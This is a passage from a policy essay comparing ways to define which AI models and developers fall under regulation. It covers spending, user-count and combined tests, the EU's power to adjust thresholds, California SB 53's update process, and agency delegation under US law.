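
This approach would cover internal activity without a definition of deployment. Ball and Ramakrishnan give examples of risks that rules about individual models can miss:

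- A foreign government steals a secret training method and uses it to build powerful models of its own.
- A developer uses a model to trade on financial markets, and the danger comes partly from the other software and staff involved.
- A highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons works with a weaker model that does.
- Dozens of small models work in parallel and together match a large one.

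A company test would also avoid some arguments about when a modified model becomes a new one. The developer could report at regular intervals on major new abilities it finds in any of its models, and report big decisions in between. That would suit internal models, which developers can change every day.

Spending and compute tests can cover different laboratories. At $2 per chip-hour, a laboratory that trained 20 models with 5 × 10^25 operations each would spend about $1.4 billion on computing. It would meet the $1 billion spending test, but none of its models would reach California's threshold. A laboratory that spent $600 million a year and trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer in California but would not meet the spending test.

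Developers could usually tell from their budgets whether the law would cover them before they trained anything, but there would still be accounting disputes. If a laboratory buys $3 billion of chips and uses them for five years, the sample wording leaves unclear whether it has spent $3 billion in the first year or $600 million in each of the five. The laboratory would also have to decide how much of a shared data centre's cost counts as research.

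A company might split its research among affiliates so that none of them spent $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this, such as asking whether companies are under common control. They add that evasion would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier. This is mostly convincing, though writing a common-control rule into the statute would be safer than leaving it to the courts.

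New entrants are a bigger problem. Counting only AI research spending avoids covering big firms in other industries, a concern Bommasani and colleagues raised, but it can still miss important newcomers. The security company would have to spend more than 80 times as much before the test covered it. Lowering the threshold to $10 million would cover it, along with many harmless start-ups.

A company test also does little about models that have leaked or that anyone can download. It covers the original developer, but not the thousands of people who may later run the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company rules may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread well beyond the leading firms, and say they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure, and warn that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty. When they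 wrote this in July 2025, they were describing a possible future. Hacking abilities have since largely spread in this way, as Epoch estimates that the best open models are only about half a year behind the closed ones.

Their argument is therefore strongest for large laboratories' internal models, which release-based laws handle worst, but it gives little reason to drop other tests for everyone else.

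### Counting users

An impact test covers a model if many people use it or if people use it for important decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act already regulates websites this way, putting extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

User numbers are a sensible measure when harm grows with use. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice to one person in a thousand, it harms 100 people when it has 100,000 users and 100,000 people when it has 100 million. But user numbers are a poor measure of catastrophic misuse, which may need only one user. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* therefore treats how a company deploys a model as a useful factor but usually not enough on its own.

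A developer also can't count its users before release, so an impact test comes too late to require precautions in training. A start-up could be covered within weeks if its app became popular. Developers of open models may never know how many people use their models, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, so regulators would need another way to monitor the market.

The security company has 50 employees, so its count is at most 50 users. A frontier laboratory's unreleased model might have a few thousand users, all of them employees, and still write most of the code for its successor. Regulators could measure an internal model's importance in other ways, such as by the share of the company's research it does, but they would depend on the company for the figures.

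### Combining tests

Most legislators who are dissatisfied with a single test add a second one, and who is covered then depends on whether the law requires both. California's upper tier requires training compute above 10^26 operations *and* revenue above $500 million. Each condition excludes some developers, and the security company meets neither. A law that instead covered models with high training compute *or* a fixed level of hacking skill would cover the company, but the company might not know until it had tested the model.

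| Test | Can it apply before harm? | Can developers tell in advance? | Small developers | Internal models | The security company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability compared with today's best | yes, once the model exists | only roughly | covered if the model is good enough | covered, but hard to find | probably not covered |
| Fixed level of hacking skill | yes, once the model exists | only roughly | covered if the model is good enough | covered, but hard to find | covered |
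| AI spending above $1 billion | yes, before training | usually | not covered | covered | not covered |
| Number of users | not before release | no | covered if popular | not covered | not covered |
| Compute and revenue, as in California's upper tier | yes, before training | usually | not covered | partly covered | not covered |

*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) recommends using compute as a first filter and capability evaluations to correct its mistakes. It also suggests exempting a model from some duties if it has been in use for months without materially adding to a given risk. That works better for public models than for internal ones, because an internal model's clean record may only reflect a lack of outside monitoring.

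Ball and Ramakrishnan mention another combination, in which training a single large model would bring all of a developer's risky activities under the law. SB 53 has a similar trigger, but the safety frameworks it requires only have to cover the developer's frontier models. Under the broader version, a laboratory that had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations would also have to manage the risks of its small internal models. This would fill a gap at large laboratories at little extra cost, since they already have safety staff. It would not affect the security company, which has trained no large model.

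California's November 2026 recommendations have a much wider scope, proposing that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Read literally, that phrase would cover the security company without any test of size or ability. But a spam filter is an AI model under SB 53's base definition, so the phrase could also cover most of the software industry. A few basic duties, such as protecting dangerous models from theft, might be reasonable for everyone. The recommendations also call for independent testing at every stage of development, which would make no sense for a spam filter, so any bill based on them would still need a way to distinguish between models.

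### How the EU can change its thresholds

Whatever test lawmakers choose, its figures will go out of date. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by a threshold of theoretical speed. Ordinary computers soon reached that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective for several years.

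In the EU, the Commission can make such changes under Article 51(3). It can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does this through a delegated act, a binding measure that changes limited parts of a law without a new legislative process. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the act.

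If the Commission lowered the threshold to 10^24 operations, it would presume that the security company's model had high-impact capabilities, provided the model was general-purpose. The company could try to rebut this by showing that its model was a year behind the best models. So even a much lower threshold might not keep the company in the upper tier.

EU law doesn't let the Commission use this power to change the essential elements of an act, so it probably couldn't replace the model-based tier with one based on company spending. It can change the 10^23 figure for general-purpose models more freely because that figure appears only in its own guidelines.

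### Why California needs a new statute each time

An earlier version of SB 53 would have given a similar power to California's attorney general, who could have updated the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of that version. The September 2025 amendments removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Legislature's later analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes in yearly reports, and only the legislature can enact them. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no end date for these reports.

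This process is slow. If the legislature acts on the department's first report in 2027, an ordinary statute would usually take effect in January 2028, 19 months after public comments for the report closed. If training efficiency triples each year, reaching the same ability will by then take less than a fifth of the compute it took when comments closed. An urgency bill could take effect sooner, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

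The department's instructions also favour compute or spending over capability, because its definitions should be simple to apply, predictable for developers and verifiable by outsiders. According to the legislature's analysis, the department may still recommend criteria based on capability.

According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department's updates should keep the term "frontier model" focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and "frontier developer" on developers at the frontier. The security company and its model aren't at the frontier, so a recommendation to cover them would fit poorly with the department's instructions, however dangerous the model was. The legislature could ignore that limit because it can write any definition it likes.

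*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by lead writer Scott Singer, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape for years how California manages AI risks.

### Statute or agency?

Agencies can update a definition more easily than a legislature, and they often know more about the subject. A statutory definition has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. The Institute for Law & AI's paper describes a way to get some of the advantages of each, in which Congress writes a broad definition and tells an agency to fill in and update the details.

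Agencies can be slow, though. A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. This takes several months to several years, and White House review of important rules can add several more months. Congress can set deadlines or shorten these steps. Agencies can skip some of them for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for a rule on exports of AI chips to China.

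Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it riskier for Congress to leave statutory terms vague. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Institute's paper illustrates the change with a dispute over the phrase "small electric motor". In 2010, the Department of Energy decided that the phrase covered motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. A court upheld the rule in 2011 because the law was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. Since the 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, a court would generally choose the reading it found best. A company could bring the same kind of challenge if a statute used the term "frontier model" and an agency set the numerical threshold without clear authority.

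Congress can largely avoid this problem by expressly telling the agency to define the term. But permission to change a numerical threshold may not extend to changing the kind of test. In the paper's hypothetical, a licensing law lets the Commerce Department set the "technical conditions" for a frontier model, and the department uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then a new kind of AI is invented that needs little training compute, and the department adds a capability test. A court might strike down the new test under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance.

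If CAISI's definition were to bind companies, the statute enacting Maldonado's proposal should therefore say that CAISI may define models by their capabilities and may replace one measure with another. It should also guide CAISI on what the definition is meant to achieve. Courts currently accept very general instructions to agencies, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much only twice, both in 1935. But some justices want a stricter rule. These doctrines concern federal agencies, so they don't settle how much power California could give its own agencies.

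Arnold and Bernardo think that a way to update an AI law is perhaps its most important part. They say the final version of SB 1047 had none except an inflation adjustment, but the bill also let a state agency change the compute thresholds from 2027. They acknowledge that companies fear sudden changes, that legislators fear agencies will extend a law far beyond its purpose, and that state agencies may lack expertise. They recommend regular reviews on a predictable timetable, enough money and expert advice for the agency, and a clause that states the purpose of future updates.

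One of their sample clauses would let updates cover only models that are the most advanced "in at least one domain" or that "materially and substantially increase" a named risk. The first condition alone would exclude the security company's model, as California's instructions do. The second would let an agency include it if the agency could show that year-old hacking skills in a small company's model still added substantially to the risk of a serious attack.
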